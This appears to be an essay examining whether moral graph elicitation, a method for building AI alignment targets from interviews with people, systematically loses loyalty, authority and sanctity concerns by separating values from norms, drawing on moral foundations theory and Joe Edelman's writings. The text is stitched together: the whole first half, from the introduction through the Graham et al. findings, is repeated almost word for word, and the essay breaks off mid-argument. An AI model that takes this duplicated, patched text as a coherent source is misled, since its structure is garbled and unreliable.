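# Whether separating values from social norms filters out loyalty, authority and sanctity

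## What are moral graph elicitation and the binding moral foundations?

Moral graph elicitation is a method for working out which values an AI system should act on. A language model interviews people about what matters to them in a particular situation, and the participants then judge which of the resulting values are wiser. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, sorts people's moral concerns into a handful of kinds. Psychologists call three of these, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity), the binding foundations because they think these concerns hold groups together.

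Suppose a participant tells the interviewer that people should honour their parents. The interviewer asks what she pays attention to when she honours her own. She might mention what her mother gave up to raise her, or the moments when her father's advice is worth asking for, and the method can record that. Another participant gives the same opening answer, but when asked the same question, he says he doesn't look out for anything in particular. They are his parents, and a son owes them honour. The interviewer has to keep asking, because this participant has described an obligation and hasn't yet named anything he attends to when he chooses. If people hold loyalty, authority and sanctity mostly as obligations, a method that records what people attend to could miss part of what they care about.

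### From an interview to a moral graph

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed moral graph elicitation with funding from OpenAI. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman present it as a way to build an "alignment target", a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective for a model. They think the written principles that some developers use for this are too vague, because several can apply to the same answer and nothing settles which should take priority.

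Moral graph elicitation takes its idea of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who treats values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. The paper that introduced the method gives the example of someone picking a restaurant for dinner with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open, but that is only a means to having dinner. Whether it allows the intimacy this person looks for in a friendship is a value, because it connects the choice to something they cherish.

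Klingefjord and colleagues define an attentional policy as any criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice. A policy is constitutive if the person regards attending to it as part of living well, and not merely as a means to something else. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. This definition is much narrower than ordinary usage. It excludes single words like "justice" and "family" and political commitments such as being pro-life. It also excludes norms, the shared rules about how people should behave, usually backed by approval and disapproval, although an interview can start with a norm.

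One reason for the narrow definition is that a single word can cover several values. Klingefjord (2024), in a talk also titled *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, used honesty as his example. One person being honest notices how their words feel in their body, another watches for ways a listener could hear a stronger claim than intended, and a third justifies each statement with rigorous methods. Moral graph elicitation counts these as three values.

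The process starts with a scenario, a situation where it is unclear how a model should behave. In the 2024 study, the scenarios were questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, and each participant said what ChatGPT should consider when answering one of them.

GPT-4 then conducts the interview. People are not used to describing their values as attentional policies, and Klingefjord and colleagues found that they usually talk about goals, norms, rules or slogans instead. The chatbot's instructions therefore give it several ways to continue:

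- It can ask what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value they seem to be describing.
- If the participant has offered a rule or slogan, it can ask what good thing the rule is there to make possible.
- It can ask for a story about a time when the participant lived by the value.
- If no story comes to mind, it can ask about someone the participant admires, and what that person would pay attention to.

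An earlier report on the same study, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, gives an example of what this questioning is meant to uncover. A participant might say that a girl considering an abortion should talk to her local religious leader. The report treats this as a rule and looks for the reason behind it, which could be that the girl ought to have wise mentors in her life. The report concedes in a footnote that there isn't always a value beneath a rule. When there isn't, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the participant. A participant can therefore finish the interview with a card they like even though it has replaced their original concern.

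Once the chatbot has a set of attentional policies, its instructions tell it to check that they are constitutive for this participant. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how often the check removes anything. A separate prompt then turns the surviving policies into a values card, which is a short list of constitutive attentional policies with a title and a summary. The participant can ask for changes until they are satisfied. Here is a complete card from the parenting scenario:

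| Part of the card | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | Inspiring Discipline |
| Summary | ChatGPT should inspire and instill discipline. |
| Attentional policy | EXAMPLES of discipline that can inspire the user |
| Attentional policy | ROLE MODELS that embody discipline |
| Attentional policy | STRATEGIES for instilling discipline |
| Attentional policy | SENSE OF ACHIEVEMENT that comes from disciplined actions |

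The policies are the most important part. In his talk, Klingefjord told the audience they could ignore the title and description, which a model generates. The capitalized words show what a person with this value would look for.

Different participants often produce nearly the same card, so the system merges duplicates. It uses embeddings (numerical representations in which similar texts lie close together) to compare a new card's attentional policies with those of existing cards. It then uses a language model to check whether two neighbouring cards express the same value. The stated criteria are strict. Someone following either card would have to attend to exactly the same things, and the participant who produced one card would have to feel that the other fully captured what they care about. The cards must also be similarly detailed, and both participants must be willing to regard any remaining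 difference as an oversight. When the system finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. A participant may therefore approve wording from someone else's interview, although 95% of participants later said that their merged card represented them well.

The method compares the collected cards to settle which value should guide a model when several apply. GPT-4 picks pairs of values in which one could plausibly be a wiser version of the other, and for each pair it writes a story about a person who moves from one to the other. In one story, the person moves from Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity, a card whose policies include signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. The context is a situation where motivation is an issue.

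To build the story, the model first identifies what both values are about, in this case personal growth and a sense of achievement. It then states the person's new understanding that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone. Finally, it reworks the old attentional policies one at a time, replacing strategies for instilling discipline with guiding the user towards their passions. In the finished story, the narrator used to push through routines and ended up exhausted. Then a conversation with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy, unforced research.

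Each participant reads three such stories, which the system selects for their similarity to the participant's own value. They say whether the person in each story became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. A move from one value to another counts as an upgrade when participants judge it a gain in wisdom.

One value is "wiser" than another in a context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs to choose by the second. The first value may clarify what was important about the second all along, or balance it against other important concerns. Deciding that something fundamentally different matters does not count, and Klingefjord and colleagues call that a shift in focus. They also admit that participants may not apply the definition as intended, so they use the stories to steer them towards it. Participants therefore see a case for moving from one value to the other before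 they vote, not just the two cards.

If a majority agrees, the move becomes an arrow in the moral graph, a network of values in which each arrow records agreement that one value is wiser than another in a context. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes a somewhat stricter rule, which discards an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way or if the answers are too scattered. Formally, the graph is a collection G = (S, C, U, V, E) of scenarios, contexts, users, values and edges (the arrows). The researchers supply the scenarios and users, and the process produces the rest.

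To find the winning values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. In its standard form, the score of a value v is:

r(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ r(u)/out(u)

N is the number of values. The sum runs over every value u with an arrow pointing to v, and out(u) is the number of arrows that leave u. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. An arrow from u adds more to v's score when u has a high score.

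In a graph with only three values, participants might agree that Y is wiser than X and that Z is wiser than Y. If you just count incoming arrows, Y and Z tie with one each. PageRank gives Z about 0.47, Y about 0.34 and X about 0.18, assuming the usual convention that the score of a value with no outgoing arrow is split equally among all the values. Z ranks above Y because the agreement that Y is wiser than X also raises Z's score. X would get the minimum score however many people had arrived at it in their interviews, because participants did not judge it wiser than any other value.

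### The 500-person study

For their 2024 case study, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, an online service that supplies research participants. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three scenarios:

- **Abortion:** a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
- **Parenting:** a parent has a 10-year-old who spends all his time at the computer and won't do his homework, and asks how to make him behave properly.
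- **Weapons:** a user asks for a description of the weapons that the January 6th rioters used.

The median participant finished the process in 15 minutes. The process produced a graph with 85 values, after merging, and 100 edges. The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report mentions 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider, two of which the team dropped because participants disagreed about the direction. It isn't clear how the two counts are related. In a survey about the experience, most participants said they felt well represented.

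For comparison, the team ran two studies with 300 Americans each on pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. In one, the team asked for rules for an AI chatbot in general, and in the other it used the abortion question. These studies make it possible to compare two ways of collecting public input, but not two versions of the interview, such as one designed to find the values beneath rules and one that accepts the rules as stated.

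The study was not designed to test what happens to binding concerns, which limits what we can learn from it. The abortion question lends itself to answers about the sanctity of life and religious authority, and the parenting question to answers about parental authority, but no scenario focuses on loyalty. Klingefjord and colleagues also report participants' political affiliation but no measure of their moral foundations. Affiliation is a rough but usable substitute, because political identity correlates with how much weight Americans say they give to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

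### Moral foundations theory

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first developed moral foundations theory to describe how morality differs between cultures. They compared lists of virtues from many societies and looked for widespread concerns that had a plausible evolutionary explanation. At the time, most moral psychologists limited morality to justice, rights and welfare. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, objected that this definition excludes the central concerns of conservatives and of people in many non-Western cultures.

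The original theory has five foundations. The names vary a little from paper to paper. The sample items come from the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure them:

| Foundation | Typical concerns | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Compassion, protecting vulnerable people from harm | "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue" |
| Fairness | Reciprocity, justice, rights | "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" |
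| Loyalty | Patriotism, sacrifice for the group, vigilance against traitors | "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself" |
| Authority | Obedience and respect, and the leadership and protection that superiors owe in return | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" |
| Sanctity | Purity, self-control, disgust at degradation | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" |

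Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, and loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations. The names reflect the idea that moral systems exist to restrain selfishness so that people can live together. A society can do this by protecting individuals directly and teaching everyone to respect other people's rights. It can also strengthen groups and institutions and tie people into roles and duties, as when a son honours his parents because a son owes it to them.

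The labels are only approximate. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* warns that care and fairness can be about groups and that the binding concerns can be about individuals. Graham and colleagues describe the foundations as psychological systems, rather than values or virtues, that make some stories, practices and moral arguments more appealing to a person than others. To find foundations in a moral graph, someone therefore has to read the attentional policies on each values card and decide whether, for example, a card about learning from one's elders still expresses respect for authority.

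The standard instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Mapping the Moral Domain* to cover moral concerns that existing measures left out. The usual version has 30 items with six-point scales (*Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations*). *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* describes its two parts. In the relevance part, respondents rate how much considerations such as whether someone suffered emotionally or conformed to society's traditions matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the judgment part, they rate how strongly they agree with moral statements.

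On the questionnaire, strongly agreeing that all children need to learn respect for authority is a complete answer. If the same person says this in the interview, the chatbot treats it as a rule and asks what good thing the rule makes possible. Someone can therefore score high on authority without getting a values card about authority.

The main political finding is that, in the United States, conservatives endorse the binding foundations more than liberals do. Graham and colleagues tested it in four ways:

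- 1,613 adults rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their moral thinking. Liberals gave higher ratings than conservatives to care and fairness, and conservatives gave higher ratings to loyalty, authority and sanctity.
- 2,212 people in the United States also said whether they agreed with moral statements. Allowing for age, sex, income and education, the standardized effect of being more conservative was 0.67 for loyalty, 0.62 for authority and 0.57 for sanctity. It was −0.32 for care and −0.43 for fairness.
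- 8,193 visitors to a research website said how much money they would need to do things like kicking a dog or burning their country's flag in private. Conservatives wanted substantially more money than liberals to violate the binding foundations.
- The researchers counted moral words in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons. They then had raters read the most influential words in context, and the Baptist preachers expressed more support for all three binding foundations.

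The studies differ on care and fairness. When money was involved, conservatives were slightly more reluctant than liberals to violate these foundations too, once the analysis allowed for religious attendance and other differences. Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives are more reluctant to trade off moral rules in general. In the second study, responses to the loyalty statements were only weakly related to one another, with an internal consistency of 0.24 (1 is perfect), so I would not rely on the exact size of the loyalty effect. The participants in the first three studies were volunteers who had found their way to research websites, though Graham and colleagues cite an early report of the same pattern in a nationally representative sample.

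## What are moral graph elicitation and the binding moral foundations?

Moral graph elicitation is a method for working out which values an AI system should act on. A language model interviews people about what matters to them in a particular situation, and the participants then judge which of the resulting values are wiser. Moral foundations theory is a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a handful of kinds. Psychologists call three of these, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity), the binding foundations because they think these concerns hold groups together.

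Suppose a participant tells the interviewer that people should honour their parents, and the interviewer asks what she pays attention to when she honours her own. She might talk about what her mother gave up to raise her, or about the moments when her father's advice is worth asking for, and the method can record that. Another participant starts with the same opinion, but when asked the same question he says he doesn't look out for anything in particular. He says they are his parents, and honouring them is what a son owes. The interviewer has to keep asking, because he has described an obligation he feels bound by whether or not he wants to be, and has not yet named anything he attends to when he chooses. If people hold loyalty, authority and sanctity more often as obligations like his than as things they attend to, a method built to record what people attend to could lose part of what they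 care about.

### From an interview to a moral graph

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed the method with funding from OpenAI. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman present it as a way to build an "alignment target", a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective for a model. They think the written principles that some developers use for this purpose are too vague, because several can apply to the same answer and nothing determines which should take priority.

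Their idea of a value comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. In their example, someone is picking a restaurant for dinner with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open, but only as a means to having dinner. Whether it allows the intimacy this person looks for in a friendship is a different sort of criterion, because it connects the choice to something the person cherishes.

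Klingefjord and colleagues use the term "attentional policy" for any criterion a person pays attention to when making a choice. An attentional policy is constitutive if the person sees attending to it as part of living well, not merely as a means to something else. They define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. This definition is much narrower than ordinary usage. It excludes single words like "justice" and "family", political commitments such as being pro-life, and norms, which are shared rules about how people should behave, usually backed by approval and disapproval. An interview can still start from a norm.

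The definition is narrow partly because a single word can cover several values. Klingefjord (2024), in a talk also titled *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, used honesty as his example. One person being honest notices how the words feel in their body as they speak. Another watches for ways a listener could take a stronger meaning than intended, and a third justifies each statement with rigorous methods. Moral graph elicitation counts these as three values.

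The process starts with a scenario in which it is unclear how a model should behave. In the 2024 study, the scenarios were questions a user might ask ChatGPT, and each participant said what ChatGPT should consider when answering one of them.

GPT-4 then conducts the interview. Few people describe their values as attentional policies without help, and Klingefjord and colleagues found that they usually talk about goals, norms, rules or slogans instead. The chatbot's instructions therefore give it several ways to continue:

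- It can ask what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value they seem to be describing.
- If the participant has offered a rule or slogan, it can ask what good thing the rule is there to make possible.
- It can ask for a story about a time when the participant lived by the value.
- If no story comes to mind, it can ask about someone the participant admires, and what that person would pay attention to.

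An earlier report on the same study, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, shows where this questioning should lead. A participant might say that a girl considering an abortion should talk to her local religious leader. The institute counts this as a rule, and the chatbot looks for the reason behind it, which could be that the girl ought to have wise mentors. The institute acknowledges in a footnote that some rules have no value beneath them. In those cases, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the participant. A participant can therefore finish the interview with a card they like even though the card has replaced their original concern.

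Once the chatbot has a set of attentional policies, its instructions tell it to check that they are constitutive for this participant. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how often the check removes anything. A separate prompt then turns the surviving policies into a values card, which is a short list of constitutive attentional policies with a title and a summary. The participant can ask for changes until they are satisfied. Here is a complete card from the parenting scenario:

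| Part of the card | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | Inspiring Discipline |
| Summary | ChatGPT should inspire and instill discipline. |
| Attentional policy | EXAMPLES of discipline that can inspire the user |
| Attentional policy | ROLE MODELS that embody discipline |
| Attentional policy | STRATEGIES for instilling discipline |
| Attentional policy | SENSE OF ACHIEVEMENT that comes from disciplined actions |

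The policies are the important part. In his talk, Klingefjord told the audience they could ignore the title and description, which a model generates. The capitalized words mark what a person with this value would look for.

Different participants often produce nearly the same card, so the system merges duplicates. It uses embeddings (numerical representations in which similar texts lie close together) to compare the attentional policies of a new card with those of existing cards. A language model then decides whether two neighbouring cards express the same value. The stated criteria are strict. Someone following either card must pay attention to exactly the same things, and the participant who produced one card must feel that the other fully captures what they care about. The cards must have a similar level of detail, and both participants must be willing to regard any remaining difference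 as an oversight. When the system finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. Participants may therefore approve wording from someone else's interview, although 95% later said that their merged card represented them well.

Once the cards are collected, the method needs comparisons between values to settle which one should guide a model when several apply. GPT-4 picks pairs of values in which one could plausibly be a wiser version of the other and writes a story about a person who moves between them. In one story, the person moves from Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity in a context where motivation is an issue. The policies on the Igniting Curiosity card include signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions.

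The model writes the story in stages. It first identifies what both values are really about, in this case personal growth and a sense of achievement. Next it states what the person has come to understand, which is that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone. It then revises the old attentional policies one at a time, replacing strategies for instilling discipline with guiding the user towards their passions. In the finished story, the narrator used to push through routines and ended up exhausted. A conversation with a friend about astronomy then leads to hours of happy research that the narrator doesn't have to force.

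Each participant reads three such stories, which the system selects for their similarity to the participant's own value. They say whether the person in each story became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. When participants judge that moving from one value to another made the person wiser, the move counts as an upgrade.

In this method, one value is "wiser" than another in a context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs to choose by the second. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one all along, or balance it against other important concerns. Deciding that something fundamentally different matters does not count, and Klingefjord and colleagues call that a shift in focus. They also admit that participants may not apply the definition as intended. The stories are there to steer participants towards it, so people vote after reading a case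 for moving from one value to the other, not just the two value cards.

If a majority agrees, the move becomes an arrow in the moral graph, a network of values in which each arrow records agreement that one value is wiser than another in a context. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes a somewhat stricter rule, which discards an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way or if the answers vary too widely. Formally, the graph is G = (S, C, U, V, E), which stands for scenarios, contexts, users, values and edges (the arrows). The researchers supply the scenarios and users, and the process produces the contexts, values and edges.

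To find the winning values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. In its standard form, the score of a value v is:

r(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ r(u)/out(u)

N is the number of values. The sum runs over every value u with an arrow pointing to v, and out(u) is the number of arrows that leave u. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. An arrow therefore counts for more when it comes from a value with a high score.

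If a graph has only three values, and participants agree that Y is wiser than X and that Z is wiser than Y, then Y and Z each receive one arrow and would tie on a simple count. PageRank gives Z about 0.47, Y about 0.34 and X about 0.18, assuming the usual convention that a value with no outgoing arrow shares its score among all the values. Z scores higher than Y because it also benefits from the agreement that Y is wiser than X. X gets the minimum score however many people arrived at it in their interviews, because a value rises in the ranking only if participants judge it wiser than another value.

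### The 500-person study

For their 2024 case study, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, an online service that supplies research participants. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three scenarios. In the abortion scenario, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the parenting scenario, a 10-year-old spends all his time at the computer and won't do his homework, and his parent asks how to make him behave properly. The weapons scenario is a request to describe the weapons the January 6th rioters used.

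The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the whole process. The process produced a graph with 85 values, after merging, and 100 edges. The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report mentions 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider, two of which the team dropped because participants disagreed about the direction. It isn't clear how that count relates to the 100 edges. In a survey about the experience, most participants said they felt well represented.

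The team also ran two studies with 300 Americans each on pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. In one, the team asked for rules for an AI chatbot in general, and in the other it used the abortion question. These studies allow a comparison of the interview with pol.is, but not of two versions of the interview, such as one that looks for the values beneath rules and one that accepts the rules as they stand.

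Klingefjord and colleagues did not design the study to find out what happens to binding concerns, which limits what we can learn from it. The abortion question invites answers about the sanctity of life and religious authority, and the parenting question invites answers about parental authority, but no question focuses on loyalty. The study also reports no measure of participants' moral foundations. It does report their political affiliation, which is a usable if rough substitute because Americans' political identity correlates with how much weight they say they give to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

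### Moral foundations theory

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first developed moral foundations theory to describe how morality differs between cultures. They compared lists of virtues from many societies, looking for concerns that are widespread and have a plausible evolutionary explanation. At the time, most moral psychologists limited morality to justice, rights and welfare. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, objected that this definition excludes the central moral concerns of conservatives and of people in many non-Western cultures.

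The original theory has five foundations, whose names vary slightly between papers. The sample items below come from the questionnaires psychologists use to measure the foundations.

| Foundation | Typical concerns | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Compassion, protecting vulnerable people from harm | "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue" |
| Fairness | Reciprocity, justice, rights | "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" |
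| Loyalty | Patriotism, sacrifice for the group, vigilance against traitors | "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself" |
| Authority | Obedience and respect, and the leadership and protection that superiors owe in return | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" |
| Sanctity | Purity, self-control, disgust at degradation | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" |

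Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations. Both names reflect the idea that moral systems exist to restrain selfishness so that people can live together. A society can do this by protecting individuals directly and teaching everyone to respect other people's rights. It can also strengthen groups and institutions and tie people into roles and duties. For example, a son who honours his parents because a son owes it to them is thinking in terms of a role and its duties.

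The labels are only approximate. According to *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, care and fairness can be about groups, and the binding concerns can be about individuals. Graham and colleagues describe the foundations as psychological systems, not values or virtues. These systems make some stories, practices and moral arguments more appealing to a person than others. A values card therefore doesn't specify a foundation, so someone has to read its attentional policies to decide whether a card about, say, learning from one's elders still expresses respect for authority.

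The standard instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Mapping the Moral Domain* to cover moral concerns that existing measures left out. It has 30 items with six-point scales (*Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations*). According to *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self*, the questionnaire has two parts. In the relevance part, respondents rate how much certain considerations matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally or conformed to the traditions of society. In the judgment part, they rate how strongly they agree with moral statements.

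Someone who scores high on authority in a questionnaire will not necessarily get a values card about authority from the chatbot interview. On the questionnaire, strongly agreeing that all children need to learn respect for authority is a complete answer. In the interview, the chatbot treats the same statement as a rule and asks what good thing the rule makes possible.

The main political finding is that, in the United States, conservatives endorse the binding foundations more than liberals do. In their 2009 paper, Graham and colleagues tested this in four ways:

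- 1,613 adults from several countries rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their moral thinking. Liberals gave higher ratings than conservatives to care and fairness, and conservatives gave higher ratings to loyalty, authority and sanctity.
- 2,212 people in the United States also said whether they agreed with moral statements. Allowing for age, sex, income and education, the standardized effect of being more conservative was 0.67 for loyalty, 0.62 for authority and 0.57 for sanctity. It was −0.32 for care and −0.43 for fairness.
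- 8,193 visitors to a research website said how much money they would need to do things like kicking a dog or burning their country's flag in private. Conservatives wanted substantially more money than liberals to violate the binding foundations.
- The researchers counted moral words in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons. Raters then read the most influential words in context, and they found more support for all three binding foundations in the Baptist sermons.

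However, when asked about violating moral rules for money, conservatives were slightly more reluctant than liberals to violate care and fairness as well, after the analysis controlled for religious attendance and other differences. Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives are more reluctant to trade off moral rules in general. The loyalty statements had an internal consistency of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect, so the exact size of the loyalty effect deserves little weight. The survey participants were volunteers who had found research websites themselves, although an early report from a nationally representative US sample showed the same pattern.

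The political difference is also one of degree. On average, liberals still rated the binding concerns as having some relevance, and people across the spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant. *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality* reviews further evidence that even American conservatives endorse the individualizing foundations at least as strongly as the binding ones. This makes a filter harder to detect. If the interview left out a conservative's concern about authority, that person would probably still have plenty to say about care or fairness, and could sincerely approve a card about that.

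Some psychologists doubt that the binding foundations belong in morality. *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* argues that there is no psychological evidence that ethical concerns motivate them as they motivate fairness and the avoidance of harm. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, disagree, arguing that conservatives have many moral concerns that liberals fail to recognise as moral. Whichever view is right, many people hold these concerns and regard them as moral, so a method that aims to represent a population's values needs a way to handle them.

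The theory changed in 2023, when Mohammad Atari and colleagues used data from 25 populations to build a new questionnaire in *Morality beyond the WEIRD*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society most psychology participants come from.) They found that fairness contains two distinct foundations, equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (people getting what they deserve). Care, loyalty, authority and purity stayed as they were. The samples were broader than before but still not representative, because they only included people with enough education to complete an online survey, as PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports.

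Splitting fairness does not change which three foundations make up the binding group. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions*, for example, averages the loyalty, authority and purity scores on the new questionnaire into a single measure of binding morality. The political pattern also holds. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that progressives put care and especially equality first, whereas conservatives consider all six foundations important and rate the binding three much higher than progressives do. People on both sides value proportionality.

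### Harder to express, or harder to defend

Moral graph elicitation could disadvantage binding values in the interview or in the vote, and evidence that it does so at one stage doesn't show that it does so at the other.

The claim about the interview is that it makes binding values harder to express. A participant might begin with a duty to their parents, a religious command or loyalty to their country, and end up with a card about something else. Such examples are not enough to prove the claim, because the chatbot looks for the values behind everyone's rules and slogans, including "my body, my choice". Proving it would require showing that more is lost for loyalty, authority and sanctity than for care and fairness.

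The claim about the vote is that binding values are harder to defend. Suppose a card does faithfully capture someone's loyalty to their family. Other participants may read a story in which a person replaces that value with another, and judge whether the person became wiser. If most say yes, the card falls in the ranking. That isn't necessarily a fault in the method, because the participants may have weighed both values fairly and preferred the other one. Evidence that the vote filters out binding values would have to show that the definition of wisdom, or the way GPT-4 writes the stories, puts them at a disadvantage regardless of their merits.

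Either claim could be true without the other, but the first can make the second hard to detect. If the interviews turn most binding concerns into something else, few binding values will reach a vote. A graph in which they rarely lose would then be very weak evidence of how they would fare if more of them did.

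## How does the method tell a value from a norm?

The interview's distinction between values and norms comes from Joe Edelman, who wrote the 2024 paper with two co-authors and had been working on the distinction in drafts and teaching material since at least 2021. Read carefully, his argument excludes only people who follow a norm for strategic reasons, though it can also be read as excluding every norm that a community enforces. Which reading is used matters a great deal to someone with a religious or family duty.

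### Edelman's argument

Edelman's case for keeping norms out of the definition has four steps:

1. A norm is a notion of good behaviour that a community enforces.
2. Enforcement makes it strategic to comply, because people who don't comply pay for it.
3. People therefore comply for strategic reasons, and not because complying is part of their idea of living well.
4. A value has to be part of someone's idea of living well, so norms are not values.

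He knows this is narrower than common usage. He thinks Nietzsche, Foucault, Kant and Hume all used "value" to cover norms too, and he notes that economists and sociologists often write "values and norms" without trying to separate them.

The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. Enforcement gives people a reason to comply, but they may already have a different one. The law punishes parents who starve their children, but hardly any parent feeds a child because of the law. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson separates these reasons in *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000), an essay on theories of social norms. Members of a group typically think they all ought to obey its norms, which Anderson calls the normativity of the norm. Groups also tend to back their norms with praise and blame, but that is a separate fact. Edelman starts from the praise and blame and leaves out the belief.

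Edelman (2021) gives a more careful version in a footnote to an academic draft, *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*. Edelman says that people often try to be inclusive or feminine because of some vision of how people should be. If they do so merely to spread that vision or conform to it, they are acting instrumentally, and being inclusive or feminine doesn't count as one of their values. The word "merely" limits the exclusion to people who have no other reason. If someone else followed the same norm as part of living well, it would count as a value for them. In this version, "norm" describes a rule that a group has and "value" describes how one person relates to something, so the same behaviour can be both.

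### Personal meaning and social visions

Edelman has a second way of drawing the line, which doesn't mention enforcement. He explains it in Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Two Things Oft Called Values*, an early draft of a chapter for an online textbook. When people talk about values, they sometimes mean what Edelman calls social visions, which are visions of what is right for everyone or for a group, such as what a family should be like or how a father should behave. At other times they mean things that feel right and meaningful when they do them, such as being vulnerable or creative. The chapter calls these "meaning nuggets", and the rest of the textbook calls them values.

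Edelman also has a party game for teaching the difference. Each player completes two sentences, "Everyone should be more ___" and "I find it meaningful when I'm able to be ___". They then share their words, and the others guess which sentence each word came from. Edelman concludes that the two are different because, if you know a friend well, you can often guess whether "honest" or "creative" is something they want from everyone or something they find meaningful themselves.

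The game shows that a person's values and norms can differ. It doesn't show that a person has to choose between them, because a player can write the same word in both blanks. A woman who finds meaning in looking after her elderly father may also think that everyone should be more devoted to their parents, and she may not regard these as two separate opinions.

The chapter describes a hypothetical man, Andrew, who moves from a social vision to personal meaning. He believes that dishonesty is undermining democracy, so on Monday he denounces lies and tries to set an example. He finds that being honest improves his relationships and his mood. By Tuesday he is honest for many loosely connected reasons and thinks less about setting an example. Andrew would probably say that Monday felt meaningful too, as Edelman anticipates. Edelman thinks that meaning came from a different value, taking action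 on the biggest problem Andrew could see. To check, one could ask Andrew whether spreading honesty felt less meaningful when he lacked that sense of taking action, and whether taking action felt meaningful when it had nothing to do with honesty. Both are reasonable, and the answers could count against Edelman's explanation, but the chapter reports no interviews in which anyone asked a real person these questions.

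In another draft from June, Edelman (2021) describes the difference as one between two shapes of justification. Andrew's reasons on Monday form a chain: if he is honest, honesty will spread, and if it spreads, democracy will survive. His reasons on Tuesday form a star, with many benefits that don't depend on one another. If one of those benefits were imaginary, he would still be honest. Edelman thinks social visions generally produce chains, so collecting only the stars should filter the visions out. He adds that this will also filter out what people do just to keep a job or fit in with friends.

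This works well for political programmes, which are what Edelman usually has in mind. The chapter's closing list describes social visions as theoretical, untested and politically contested, and personal meaning as concrete, tested and relatable. But the definition of a social vision also covers how a father should behave, and people have tested some traditional answers to that question by living by them for centuries. An inherited norm can be concrete and familiar to the person who follows it and still be a view about how everyone in the group should live, so it has features from both halves of the list.

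### Three tests that the method runs together

By the 2024 interview, this distinction has become three different tests. They often give the same result, so they are easy to mistake for one.

By requiring attentional policies to be constitutive, the definition tests why a person holds a commitment.

The chatbot interviewer also responds to phrasing. When someone states a rule or a slogan, it asks about the good behind it. But phrasing is a poor guide to motive. Someone might keep the rule "Never lie to a friend" because they can't imagine a good friendship without it. Someone who says "I look for ways to put my manager at ease" hasn't stated a rule, but may only want a promotion. Klingefjord and colleagues could fairly reply that the chatbot finds the motive by asking the follow-up question. That is true when the rule has a purpose. But asking it assumes that the rule exists for the sake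 of something else, and a person who thinks the rule binds them regardless will reject that assumption.

The remaining test is whether a commitment makes claims on other people. In Clearer Thinking's interview *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), Edelman explains how he helps people who disagree. They start with how they would like to live themselves and at first set aside what they want from everyone else. For example, he says the slogan "my body, my choice" contains the value that people have their own information about their own lives and grow by wrestling with their own decisions. The host, Spencer Greenberg, observes that this version leaves open whether abortion is acceptable. Edelman agrees and calls this important.

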